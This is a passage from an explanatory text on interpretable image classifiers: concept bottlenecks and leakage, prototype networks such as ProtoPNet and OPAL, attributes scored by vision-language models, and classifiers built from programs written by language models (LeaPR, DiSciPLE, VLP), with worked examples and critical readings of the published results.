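With 1,000 inputs, ten attributes, label noise of 4 and attribute noise of 1, the ratio is 1.04 ÷ 5, or about 0.21. If the noise levels are swapped, the ratio rises to 0.80. Attributes help most when there are few of them and people can label them more reliably than the class. By this standard, the ABCD features would be poor candidates, because experts agree on them less than on the final answer.

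A concept bottleneck makes at most half of the calculation readable. For birds, *f* is a weighted sum for each of the 200 species, with 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights in total. For knees, *f* is a small neural network with three layers. A reader can inspect the ten scores it receives but can't follow how it turns them into a grade. The 3.4% error rate for birds also means that, on average, nearly four of the 112 attributes are wrong for each photograph.

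### Correcting an attribute by hand

Because the label depends only on the attribute scores, a person who sees a mistake in them can fix it without retraining anything. Suppose two species differ only in wing colour, and *f* gives one of them 2 points for "black wings" and the other 2 points for "brown wings". The network scores black at 0.3 and brown at 0.7, so the brown-winged species wins by 1.4 to 0.6. If a birdwatcher corrects the scores to 1 and 0, the black-winged species wins by 2 to 0.

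Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying the right values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee features reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but only after several corrections, partly because the program chose at random which attributes to correct. For knees, independent training gave the worst results without corrections and the best when every attribute was corrected, since its *f* had learned from people's labels.

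The corrections in these tests were simulated and contained no mistakes. The bird labels also made the task easier. People had often disagreed about individual photographs, so Koh and colleagues replaced their answers with the majority answer for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. The full list of attributes therefore nearly identifies the species, and each correction supplies part of that list. Koh and colleagues corrected only attributes visible in the photograph, but they still call the bird results optimistic.

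Whether a real person could supply the right value depends on the attribute. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), which studies systems that ask a person about selected attributes, includes a set of chest X-rays with 13 yes/no attributes. A layperson can recognise a fracture or a medical device, but recognising an enlarged heart takes a nurse or a physician, and some other attributes need a radiologist. Anyone who knows the terms could read a rule that mentions all 13 attributes, but few readers could check every condition.

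### Hidden information in attribute scores

The main criticism of concept bottlenecks is that an attribute score can contain information beyond the attribute itself, which researchers call leakage. Crows and ravens both have black wings, but suppose the network tends to score "black wings" at 0.91 for crows and 0.84 for ravens. Both scores mean that the wings are black, yet *f* can separate the species by testing whether the score is above 0.875. A reader who sees "black wings" in the explanation could not tell why the answer was "crow".

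Joint training encourages leakage because the network may adjust its attribute scores to make the label easier to predict. In one test on the knees, Koh and colleagues set λ to only 0.01, and replacing the network's scores with the true attributes made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. If the scores had represented only the ten features, the true values should have helped. The network had evidently used the scores to encode other information too, although the test doesn't identify it.

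The bird results are harder to interpret. Joint training was four points more accurate than independent training, but it also got slightly more attributes right, so leakage may not explain the whole gain. When Koh and colleagues limited the joint model's scores to the range from 0 to 1 before passing them on, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.6% and corrections by hand worked better. They suspect the limit made training harder. A narrower range also leaves less room to encode extra information, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

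Anita Mahinpei and colleagues reported in 2021 that leakage can occur even when the attribute network is trained first and on its own. Rounding each score to yes or no before *f* receives it stops leakage through the exact scores. But rounding also discards real uncertainty, as when a wing is half in shadow, and a bottleneck with too few attributes then has no way to make up for what they miss. Marton Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022 to add an explicit extra channel for the missing information. Koh and colleagues had warned that if a person corrects the wing colour, such a channel may still pass on the old one.

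A second problem comes from the labels, and rounding doesn't solve it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same bird data, in which all training photographs of a species have identical attribute labels. A crow photographed with its wings hidden is still labelled as having black wings. A network can therefore learn to recognise crows by any means and then give every crow the attributes of its species. Its attribute scores would be accurate on ordinary test photographs even if none of them depended on the part it names.

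An experiment with changed backgrounds partly supports this worry. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, using one kind of scene for each species in training and a different kind in the test. The ordinary network's test accuracy was 37.3%, while the concept bottlenecks reached 50% to 52%. According to Koh and colleagues, the bottlenecks did better because many species share each attribute, so no attribute goes with a single background. But the bottlenecks got about 7% of the attributes wrong, twice as many as on the original photographs. The colour of a wing doesn't change with the scenery, so the attribute scores must have depended partly on the background.

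Concept whitening, a related method from Rudin's laboratory, replaces one standard part of a network so that a single neuron responds to each named concept. Duke Today's *Accurate Neural Network Computer Vision Without The ‘Black Box’* (2020) reports that the altered network recognised scenes as accurately as the original. But a neuron's name may only loosely describe what it responds to. In the article's example, the "bed" neuron responded strongly to a picture of an orange sunset in the early layers, apparently because of the warm colours, and the "airplane" neuron took over in later ones.

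The same article describes a skin cancer network in which the method revealed something like "irregular border", a feature nobody had labelled in the training images. Rudin treats the missing labels as a gap in the data, because they would have made the network's reasoning easier to check. Such labels would need care, because experts agree so little about borders.

### Comparing patches with stored examples

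Attributes take a lot of labelling. Prototype networks, the kind that Rudin suggests for images, need only the class of each training image, because they compare patches instead of naming attributes. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li, Rudin and colleagues introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, in 2019. It works as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a coarse grid, with a list of numbers in each cell.
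2. For every class, the network stores several prototypes. Each is the list of numbers for one patch of a training image, so a person can look at the patch.
3. For each prototype, the program finds the closest cell in the new image. If *d*² is the squared distance between the two lists, the similarity is log((*d*² + 1) ÷ (*d*² + 0.0001)).
4. It multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up for each class.

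Suppose a cardinal has two prototypes, a beak and a wing, and the closest cells in a new photograph lie at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.5. The similarities are 2.4 and 1.1, and with weights of 1 the total is 3.5. If another species has squared distances of 1 and 2, its similarities are 0.7 and 0.4, which total 1.1, so the network labels the bird a cardinal. A reader can follow this addition, but with ten prototypes for each of 200 species there are 2,000 similarities.

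In the first tests on birds, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same networks without prototypes. Later versions have reduced or removed the gap. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) compares eight earlier methods and its own with ConvNeXt-Tiny, an ordinary convolutional network from 2022. The table gives the accuracy of the main methods.

| Method | Birds | Cars | Cats and dogs | Dogs | Flowers |
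|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, no prototypes | 84.2% | 87.8% | 91.0% | 85.3% | 95.6% |
| ProtoPNet (2019) | 79.2% | 86.1% | 80.9% | 77.4% | 92.1% |
| ProtoTree (2021) | 82.2% | 86.6% | 75.0% | 58.9% | 17.5% |
| TesNet (2021) | 84.6% | 92.6% | 88.7% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| PIP-Net (2023) | 84.3% | 88.2% | 92.0% | 80.8% | 91.8% |
| LucidPPN (2025) | 81.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% | 79.5% | 95.0% |
| OPAL (2026) | 85.6% | 90.3% | 92.8% | 86.9% | 96.1% |

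ProtoTree is the closest to a rule model because it arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, where each node tests whether the image contains a patch like the one shown. It comes within two points of the ordinary network on birds but fails badly on flowers, and other researchers have had the same trouble with it. The table puts methods older than ConvNeXt at a disadvantage, because their first versions had to use weaker networks.

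OPAL gives each class five fixed slots. At every cell of the grid, the values of all the slots add up to 1, so only one slot can have a high value there. The program takes each slot's highest value in the image and chooses the class whose five values have the largest sum. If there were two slots per class, with values of 0.9 and 0.6 for a robin and 0.2 and 0.3 for a wren, the sums would be 1.5 and 0.5, and the program would choose the robin.

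Carretero and colleagues report that OPAL equalled or beat the same network without it in 39 of 45 comparisons. But some of the networks without OPAL look weak. The larger versions of ConvNeXt did worse than the smallest on birds and cars, which suggests that the training settings did not suit them. ResNet-50 reached only 72.6% on birds, ten points below the older network that Koh and colleagues used in 2020. The claim that prototypes need not reduce accuracy seems sound, but showing that they improve it would require comparisons with better-tuned networks.

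OPAL has also given up part of the original idea, since its slots are positions in a list of numbers and don't come from any training patch. To explain an answer, the program shows where each slot had its highest value, along with patches from other images where the same slot responded. This is close to training a filter and then naming it by looking at the pictures that activate it. A cell in a late layer depends on much more of the image than the patch shown, so Carretero and colleagues go too far in calling that patch the exact evidence for the slot's value.

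### Similarity that people do not see

A prototype explains something only if a person can see why the two patches are alike. ProtoPNet measures similarity as the distance between two lists of learned numbers, and nothing forces that distance to match human judgement. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that ordinary image compression or noise too faint to notice could change which patches the network treated as similar. In 2022, Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how similar the patches were, and their ratings often differed from the network's. The explanations also made participants trust wrong answers.

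Even when the resemblance is obvious, the reader doesn't know which aspect counts. A patch with a red crown may match another because of its colour, its outline or the texture of the feathers. If two readers disagree about whether a condition such as "this looks like that" holds, they have no written steps for settling it.

Later designs were meant to address this problem. PIP-Net adds a training goal that encourages each prototype to respond to the same kind of part in different images, and LucidPPN separates colour from shape so that a reader can see which of them matched. According to Carretero and colleagues, LucidPPN depends on another trained network to find the parts. It is nearly three percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on birds and almost six on dogs, though it is more accurate on cars.

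Carretero and colleagues checked OPAL in a similar way. They used the body-part labels supplied with the bird photographs to measure how consistently a slot responded to the same part, and OPAL came second among prototype methods. This is useful evidence that a slot has a stable location, but it doesn't show that people would pick the same patches as similar. Testing that would take a study with participants.

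### Attributes written by a language model

A language model can supply attributes in words at almost no cost. Asked how to recognise a robin, it will list an orange breast, a grey-brown back and a thin beak. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, then scores how well each phrase fits a photograph. It turns the photograph and the phrase into lists of numbers of equal length and calculates the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. The score of a class is the average over its attributes:

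score(class) = Σ cos(image, attribute) ÷ number of attributes.

If the three robin phrases score 0.28, 0.25 and 0.25, their average is 0.26, and the method classifies the image as a robin rather than a wren, whose phrases average 0.23. Each attribute's contribution is easy to see. Unlike a concept bottleneck, the method needs no attribute labels, so nobody has checked that a score of 0.28 means the breast is orange.

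Karsten Roth and colleagues reported in 2023 that replacing the language model's descriptions with random words or strings of characters gave similar gains in accuracy on many datasets. Every phrase still included the class name, and CLIP had already learned from captions to match a name like "robin" to pictures of the bird. Most of the accuracy may therefore come from the name, with very little from the description.

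One reply is to find attributes without using the class names. *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models* (2024) does this with an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites lists of attributes to find ones that classify better. The method outperformed the latest competing methods, which had the advantage of knowing the class names, by 18.4% on five sets of similar species from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, and by 22.2% on two sets called KikiBouba.

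This is good evidence that the attribute text matters, because no name is left that could explain the result. But the search favors any phrase whose score separates the classes, even if the score doesn't follow the phrase's meaning. For example, it could keep "pale, speckled underside" because CLIP gives the phrase a high score for photographs taken on sand. The rule would then detect the beach, even though it appears to describe the bird.

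Researchers could test for this by changing the picture. If repainting a robin's breast grey lowers the score for "orange breast" and leaves the score for "thin beak" alone, the scores follow the text. Researchers could also ask several people to check the same attributes, as Argenziano and colleagues did for moles, and compare their answers with the scores. If people disagreed about an attribute, though, their answers would not be a reliable standard for judging the network's score.

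Newer vision-language models can answer yes or no to a question such as "Is the breast orange?", and a program can use that answer as one of its steps. A yes or no is easier to compare with a person's answer than a cosine similarity of 0.28 is, but it needs the same tests.

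## Features written as programs by language models

A language model can also write the whole check as a short program that calculates a number from an image's pixels. The program runs without a neural network, and a person can read every line of it. Poesia and Sampaio introduced a method of this kind, LeaPR (Learned Programmatic Representations), in October 2025. In LeaPR, a language model writes the programs as Python functions, and decision trees classify the image by testing the numbers these functions return.

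Every function starts with a one-line description in English, such as "Average pixel intensity in the center region". Readers can check the description against the code below it.

### Two ways to search for features

LeaPR has two search procedures. F2 adapts FunSearch, a method from Google DeepMind in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score well. It works in rounds:

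1. The language model receives a list of existing functions with a score for each, and writes ten new ones.
2. A program runs the new functions on 10,000 training examples and discards any that crash, take too long or return an invalid number.
3. It trains a random forest on the remaining functions and calculates how much each one contributes to the forest's decisions. These shares become the scores for the next round.

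After 100 rounds there are up to 1,000 functions. One prompt for colour images contains ten shares that add up to about 1. A function that compares horizontal and vertical changes in brightness has a share of 0.159, and one that counts pixels that are mostly blue has a share of 0.117.

The other procedure, D-ID3, grows a single decision tree and requests functions for one leaf at a time. It builds on ID3, a tree-learning algorithm that Ross Quinlan published in 1986. ID3 chooses each question from a fixed list of features, whereas D-ID3 has new features written when it needs them:

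1. Find the leaf where the tree makes the most errors.
2. Give the language model the questions that lead to this leaf and the labels of a few training images in it.
3. Have it write ten functions that might separate those images.
4. Keep the function that separates the classes best, and split the leaf with it.
5. Repeat up to 1,000 times.

Suppose a leaf contains 60 eights and 40 fives. It labels them all 8, so it makes 40 errors. A new function returns a value above some cutoff for 34 of the fives and 6 of the eights. Splitting the leaf at that cutoff gives one leaf with 34 fives and 6 eights and another with 54 eights and 6 fives, so the errors fall from 40 to 12.

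F2 searches for functions that help with the whole dataset, while D-ID3 searches for functions that resolve a particular confusion. Poesia and Sampaio keep only the functions from each method and train a new random forest of 500 trees on them. A D-ID3 run with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost between $0.50 and $5, and an F2 run cost about a tenth as much. Runs took 5 to 24 hours on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

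### Accuracy on digits and clothes

Poesia and Sampaio tested LeaPR on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes in ten classes. They compared it with two convolutional networks and with a random forest that used the raw pixels.

| Classifier | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.71% | 89.54% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 98.8% | 90.94% |
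| Random forest on raw pixels | 95.6% | 88.29% |
| LeaPR, F2 with GPT-5 mini | 92.54% | 85.77% |
| LeaPR, F2 with GPT-4o mini | 89.26% | 80.26% |
| LeaPR, D-ID3 with GPT-5 mini | 96.91% | 88.51% |
| LeaPR, D-ID3 with GPT-4o mini | 93.71% | 83.80% |

The best version has an error rate of 3.09% on MNIST, more than twice that of ResNet-50, though Poesia and Sampaio describe it as comparable to the networks. The two networks are also weak for this dataset, since a network with only two convolutional layers reached 99.21% accuracy in the work on soft decision trees.

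The more informative comparison is with the forest on raw pixels, which is more accurate than three of the four LeaPR versions on both datasets. The fourth, D-ID3 with GPT-5 mini, beats the forest by 1.3 percentage points on digits and 0.22 points on clothes. The difference on clothes is only 22 of 10,000 test pictures and could easily be due to chance. So the written functions made the inputs more meaningful but hardly improved accuracy. Poesia and Sampaio call the two datasets "sanity checks" because forests on raw pixels are already nearly as accurate on them as networks.

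The language models received no images, so they had to guess from general knowledge what the pictures look like and how the classes would differ in a small greyscale grid. The prompt for one leaf, for example, lists five samples only by class number (9, 6, 7, 4 and 4). Both models were also small and dated from 2024 and 2025. Replacing the older with the newer raised accuracy by three to six points in every row, so a current model that can look at the pictures might do considerably better.

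LeaPR did far better at judging chess positions, where the program predicts the chance that White will win. A forest that used only the piece on each square had a typical error of 0.248, and the best LeaPR version reduced it to 0.156. A large transformer trained on 250 times as many positions had an error of 0.161. Chess positions already consist of named things, and the language model can draw on useful facts about them, such as what a passed pawn is. In an image, the function must first find the thing it describes among the pixels.

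### A line-end counter for thick strokes

For a leaf that contained mostly eights and fives, D-ID3 chose a function that counts "endpoints". According to the function's description, an endpoint is an ink pixel with only one ink neighbour among the eight pixels around it, and loops like 0 and 8 have few endpoints while open strokes like 5 have some. A language model produced this definition without seeing a digit, and it is the same as the definition of a line end in the section on holes and edges.

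That definition fails on thick strokes unless a program thins them first. The Python function *endPoints* from crispy-learn, which does the same task, takes a drawing already reduced to a skeleton. A contributor to the user forum for MATLAB software (MathWorks, 2017) warned that endpoints are very difficult to find without this step.

The description of the LeaPR function doesn't mention thinning. Poesia and Sampaio report that GPT-5 mini implemented the function correctly in 30 lines with numpy, a Python library for calculations on grids of numbers. Numpy has no thinning function, so any thinning would have to be written from scratch within those lines. If the code follows its description literally, it counts places where a tip narrows to a line one pixel wide and stray pixels that touch the ink at a single corner, but not the ends of thick strokes.

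Such a function can still help separate fives from eights, because fives have two free ends, some of which taper to a point, while most eights have none. D-ID3 would therefore choose it even if it missed most of the ends. A person counting ends by eye would often get 2 where the program gets 0, and that count would send the drawing down a different branch of the tree. The code may correctly implement the written definition and still not measure what a reader understands by "endpoint".

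### Descriptions that do not match the code

Poesia and Sampaio print the code of several other image functions in full, and some of them don't match their descriptions. One is described as "Ratio of edge pixels to the total number of pixels". Its code counts the pixels where brightness changes from top to bottom, adds the pixels where it changes from left to right, and divides by the size of the image. A pixel where both happen counts twice, so the result is 2 for a picture that gets steadily brighter towards the lower right. Any change in brightness counts as an edge, however faint. The first question in the printed tree path compares this function's output with a cutoff of 0.344.

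Another function, described as the "bright spot proportion", returns the fraction of pixels brighter than the picture's 90th percentile. By definition, this is about 10% in any picture with finely varied brightness, so the result is nearly constant. If a fifth of the picture is pure white sky, the 90th percentile is also pure white, no pixel is brighter, and the function returns 0, where a reader would expect a high value.

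A third function measures the proportion of strongly green pixels as a "vegetation cue". It counts a pixel only if green is its largest color value and is above the 60th percentile of green in the same picture. At most 40% of the pixels can meet the second requirement, so even a photograph filled by a lawn scores no more than 0.4.

All three mistakes are easy to find by reading a few lines of code, which is an advantage over a filter that somebody has labelled "bathtub", but a person has to do the reading. The forest trains on the returned numbers, not the descriptions, so a wrong description does not lower accuracy and the search does not select against it. In the prompt for colour images, the function for bright spots had a share of 0.080, the lowest of the ten functions listed but only about a fifth below their average.

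### Background colours in bird photographs

The readable descriptions proved useful when a LeaPR model made a systematic error. Waterbirds is a set of photographs used to test whether a model can tell land birds from water birds. Most land birds appear in front of land and most water birds in front of water. A model that Poesia and Sampaio trained with F2 and GPT-5 mini correctly labelled 100% of the land birds in front of land, but only 84% of those in front of water.

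To find the cause, they calculated SHAP values for the first land bird that the model had mistaken for a water bird. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the features. It adds the features to the calculation one at a time, measures how much each one changes the predicted probability, and averages each feature's change over all possible orders.

Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of a water bird with no information about the picture, 40% given only the saturation, 50% given only the share of blue, and 70% given both. Saturation adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 15 points. Blue adds 20 or 30, so its value is 25 points. Together they account for the full rise of 40 points.

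For the mistaken land bird, the three highest values belonged to these functions:

| Description | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Average colour saturation in the central region | 0.044 |
| Ratio of blue to green in the central region | 0.042 |
| Share of clearly green pixels in the central region | 0.030 |

According to their descriptions, the second and third functions detect vegetation. The language model also wrote functions meant to detect the bird itself, such as one that counts reddish pixels in the centre, but the forest made little use of them. With neural network features, the same analysis would have produced three numbered neurons, and somebody would have had to work out what they respond to.

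Poesia and Sampaio could notice the drop from 100% to 84% only because the dataset records each picture's background, and the same comparison works for any black box. The functions then helped them find out what the model had used instead of the bird, but the three values add up to only 0.116, and the rest of the prediction is spread over many other functions. The case study does not test this diagnosis. A test would be to remove the vegetation functions, retrain the forest and check whether accuracy on birds in front of water rises.

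### Many readable functions in one forest

Poesia and Sampaio claim that people can easily inspect and understand both the features and the predictions. This is true of most individual functions. For example, the function for endpoints is 30 lines long, and anyone who knows some Python can follow it in a few minutes.

The whole model is too large for a person to work through by hand. To predict one label, they would have to calculate up to 1,000 numbers from the image, answer up to 50 questions in each of 500 trees, and count the votes. Even ten questions per tree would require 5,000 answers. In Lipton's terms, the model is close to decomposable but far from simulatable. SHAP values summarize a single prediction, but they leave things out, which is Rudin's objection to explanations of black boxes in general.

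The published table does not include a single shallow tree built on the same functions. D-ID3 already builds a tree during its search, so adding this comparison would take little extra work, and it would show how much the accuracy depends on the forest. A tree with 20 functions and 90% accuracy on digits would be more useful to a reader than a forest with 1,000 functions and 97% accuracy.

Another limit Poesia and Sampaio name is that no LeaPR function can use the result of another. The prompt requires each one to be "complete and standalone". In a convolutional network, edge detectors feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors, and every later layer can reuse them. A LeaPR function for "has a round wheel" would need its own code for edges, curves and circles, and the function for "has two wheels" would need the same code again. Poesia and Sampaio consider such layers of features the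 main advantage of deep networks and think LeaPR will need them to compete on harder tasks.

### Programs that call a segmentation network

A program can avoid much of this work by using a neural network to find objects. *DiSciPLE* (Mall, Phoo and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with satellite images. Its programs estimate a quantity, such as how many people live in an area, instead of choosing a label. Their basic building block is GRAFT, a segmentation network that takes an image and a phrase such as "residential building" and marks the matching pixels. The program then does arithmetic with the marked areas.

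The search starts with 100 programs that a small open language model, Llama 3 8B, writes from a one-line description of the task. A program P receives the score

s(P) = Σ M(P(x), y) ÷ n,

where *x* is one of the *n* training examples, *y* is the right value and M measures the error. The language model then receives pairs of good programs with their scores and combines each pair into a new one, sometimes with a further change. This continues for 15 generations. Each program returns a list of features f₁, f₂ and so on, and the final estimate is

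w₀ + w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …,

with weights fitted to the training data. Suppose the features are the shares of an area covered by residential buildings and by highways, with weights of 4 and 2 and a constant of 1. If the buildings cover 0.3 of the area and the highways 0.1, the estimate is 1 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 2.4. When the program predicts the base-10 logarithm of people per square mile, that means about 250 people.

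Mall and colleagues added two steps. A "critic" sorts the training examples by land use, calculates the error for each type of land use, and has the language model improve the program where the error is highest. A simplifier deletes code that doesn't affect the result, along with features whose weight is below 5% of the largest. The simplifier was meant to keep programs readable, but it also reduced the error for population density from 0.287 to 0.261. The 5% threshold is only safe if all features are on a similar scale, because a feature with large values, such as a distance in metres, can have a tiny weight and still strongly affect the prediction.

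The table gives average errors, so lower is better. "Near" test areas are close to the training areas, and "far" ones are in a different region. For biomass, the training areas were in Massachusetts and Maine, and the far test area was in Washington State.

| Method | Population, near / far | Poverty, near / far | Biomass, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average | 0.670 / 0.673 | 1.613 / 1.591 | 42.15 / 74.15 |
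| Concept bottleneck | 0.830 / 0.795 | 1.229 / 1.257 | 26.33 / 44.19 |
| Small deep network | 0.443 / 0.662 | 1.238 / 1.284 | 30.72 / 35.27 |
| Large deep network | 0.397 / 0.446 | 1.170 / 1.344 | 21.15 / 35.41 |
| Programs without evolution | 0.470 / 0.702 | 1.525 / 1.510 | 38.80 / 55.11 |
| DiSciPLE | 0.261 / 0.381 | 1.077 / 1.134 | 24.79 / 31.10 |

Mall and colleagues report in their abstract that DiSciPLE had 35% lower error for population density than the closest uninterpretable method, while their table gives 34%. DiSciPLE was the most accurate method in every column of the table except biomass in nearby places, where the large network was more accurate. Its advantage in distant regions suggests that a few named quantities carry over to new places better than learned features do.

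The comparison favored DiSciPLE in several ways. No task had more than 4,000 training examples, and deep networks usually need many more. The concept bottleneck was a weak baseline for population density, where it did worse than always predicting the average. On that task, the programs also used data on 42 kinds of land use from OpenStreetMap, a map drawn by volunteers, so people had already done some of the visual recognition. If the deep networks had only the satellite images, part of DiSciPLE's lead may come from the map.

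On a harder set of 34 population statistics, such as age groups and education, DiSciPLE's error was 0.816, compared with 0.825 for the concept bottleneck and 0.858 for always predicting the average. Hardly any method could predict these statistics from overhead images.

Mall and colleagues also asked a PhD student who works on biomass to write a program with the same tools. After about an hour and a half, the student's best program had an error of 37.65 nearby and 53.20 far away, much higher than DiSciPLE's. The comparison includes only one person, and the researchers say that experts would normally spend days on such a problem.

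Meaningful names and descriptions for the building blocks helped the search. When Mall and colleagues gave the blocks meaningless names and removed their descriptions, the error for population density rose from 0.26 to 0.84, worse than always predicting the average. So the search relied on the language model's background knowledge of highways and houses, which is partly why the finished programs are readable.

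A reader can check a marked area against the image more easily than a score for "residential building". But each pixel in satellite images of this kind covers ten by ten metres, so a detached house fills only one or two pixels, and a person can't tell by eye whether the network marked it correctly.

### Short rules over a network's answers

*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division of labour to photographs. Most of its tasks resemble Bongard problems, puzzles in which one group of pictures follows a rule, another group breaks it, and the solver must state the rule. The method, VLP, learns the rule from 12 or 20 labelled pictures in three steps.

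1. A vision-language model looks at the pictures and lists objects, properties and actions that might matter, such as "birthday cake", "lit" and "blow".
2. For each picture, the same model records which of these it finds.
3. An ordinary search program combines the words with "and", "or", "not" and counting, and looks for the rule that fits the most pictures.

The search tries promising words first. The weight of a word is

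w = (n⁺ ÷ N⁺) × (n⁺ ÷ (n⁺ + n⁻)),

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of positive and negative pictures that contain it, and N⁺ is the number of positive pictures. With six positive pictures, a cake that appears in all six and in one negative picture gets 1 × 6/7 = 0.86. Candles in all six and in three negative pictures get 0.67, and a person in one of each gets 0.08. If several rules fit equally well, the one whose parts have the highest combined weight wins. For one task, the result was:

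```
(and (exists_object (get_objects IMG) candles)
     (exists_object (get_objects IMG) birthday cake))
```

In words, the rule requires a picture to contain both candles and a birthday cake. When the vision-language model had to generate the rule by itself, it included only candles, a condition that one of the negative pictures also meets.

The next table shows the accuracy of five models on new pictures, first alone and then with VLP. Guessing gives 50%. The first four datasets contain photographs, and CLEVR-Hans3 contains computer-generated scenes of cubes, balls and cylinders.

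| Model | Bongard-HOI | Bongard-OpenWorld | Bongard-RWR | COCOLogic | CLEVR-Hans3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 60.5 → 77.7 | 59.2 → 67.5 | 47.2 → 53.9 | 71.5 → 81.0 | 48.3 → 74.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 66.9 → 74.3 | 62.5 → 64.7 | 51.4 → 52.8 | 78.4 → 76.7 | 48.3 → 73.3 |
| Kimi-VL | 59.8 → 69.4 | 58.6 → 59.4 | 46.4 → 52.5 | 77.9 → 70.1 | 50.0 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2 → 68.8 | 66.2 → 62.9 | 49.7 → 49.2 | 73.2 → 80.5 | 46.1 → 86.1 |
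| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.0 → 74.5 | 68.5 → 66.3 | 55.8 → 58.3 | 73.9 → 79.1 | 50.0 → 66.1 |

VLP improved 20 of the 25 results, with the largest gains on the artificial scenes, and lowered five, all on photographs. On Bongard-RWR, no model did much better than guessing, with or without VLP. Wüst and colleagues attribute the losses on Bongard-OpenWorld to labelling errors in the dataset, since a strict rule that fits a wrongly labelled example will fail on new pictures, while a vague rule may still work.

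GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, scored 78.5% on COCOLogic and 65.0% on CLEVR-Hans3 with extended reasoning and no rules. With VLP, the version without extended reasoning scored 81.8% and 68.3% and generated less than a sixth as much text. These figures come from one run each, and newer models may gain less from the added search.

Unlike LeaPR's forests, the finished rules are short enough for a person to simulate in seconds, for example by checking a photograph for candles and a cake. The tasks are also much smaller, with one yes/no question each instead of ten or 1,000 classes, so the results don't show whether rules would stay short with many labels.

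The vision-language model still checks the conditions, and it can omit properties of the objects. Wüst and colleagues found that InternVL3-8B listed "small" and "large" as relevant properties but often failed to record an object's size. When the size is missing, the rule treats "there is a large cube" as false. Because the lists are readable, the researchers could see what was missing, and they added a function that queries each object's size directly. With this function, an InternVL3 model reached 96% on CLEVR-Hans3. For Qwen3, they noticed that some rules relied on red and gold, which happened to correlate with the right answer in the training scenes. Deleting the two words from the vocabulary raised accuracy by 13.3 points.

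These repairs went further than the Waterbirds case because the researchers changed the rules' vocabulary and measured the effect. But VLP doesn't keep track of individual objects, so its rules can't express some things a person would say about a picture, such as that the cup is to the left of the plate. Accuracy also doesn't show how often the recorded lists match what people would write down for the same pictures.

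*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to do more of the visual detection in code. A vision-language model names the important objects in a puzzle, and each becomes a Python function, such as one that finds the triangles in an image. The program must first detect the objects and then classify the image from those detections. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and repairs the code. A function that runs without crashing but marks a square as a triangle produces no error message, so a person would have to check what it marked.

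### A readable program for natural photographs

The most ambitious recent program of this kind works on natural photographs and builds features from other features. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write an image-processing program, specifying its filters directly instead of training them. The program predicts how strongly different parts of a person's visual cortex, the brain region that processes sight, respond to each photograph, but it doesn't label the photographs.

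After 600 rounds of revision, the program had 865 lines and produced 9,996 features from 14 kinds of calculation. Some of these calculations measure stripes of a given width and direction, much as wavelets do, or contrast between red and green. Others use the results of earlier steps. One measures curvature, or how quickly the direction of a contour changes, and another multiplies pairs of feature maps to record which patterns occur together. LeaPR's standalone functions can't reuse earlier results in this way, because each has to start from the pixels.

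Each prediction is a fitted weighted sum of the features. Mehta and colleagues tested the features on a second dataset, with different people and photographs. In the early visual areas, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.443, compared with 0.400 for the best of seven older methods with readable formulas. In later areas, which respond more to objects and scenes, it was 0.317 compared with 0.256. Most of the improvement during the search came in the first nine rounds, when the agent rediscovered the striped filters that neuroscientists have used for decades.

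Mehta and colleagues also tested whether a short description was enough to reproduce the program. They gave a 185-word summary to fresh sessions of a language model, which had to write the program again without seeing the original. The rebuilt versions reached a correlation of 0.451 on the first dataset, compared with 0.488 for the original. This resembles the test for a human-computable feature, but with language models instead of people.

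Some of that agreement may come from what the models already know about vision. For a set of language tasks, Mehta and colleagues also had models rebuild programs without any description. The predictions of these programs correlated at 0.51 with those of the originals, compared with 0.74 when the model had the description. The description therefore helps, but a model can reproduce part of the program without it. People who had only the 185 words might do worse, and they would need a computer to calculate the nearly 10,000 features for each photograph.
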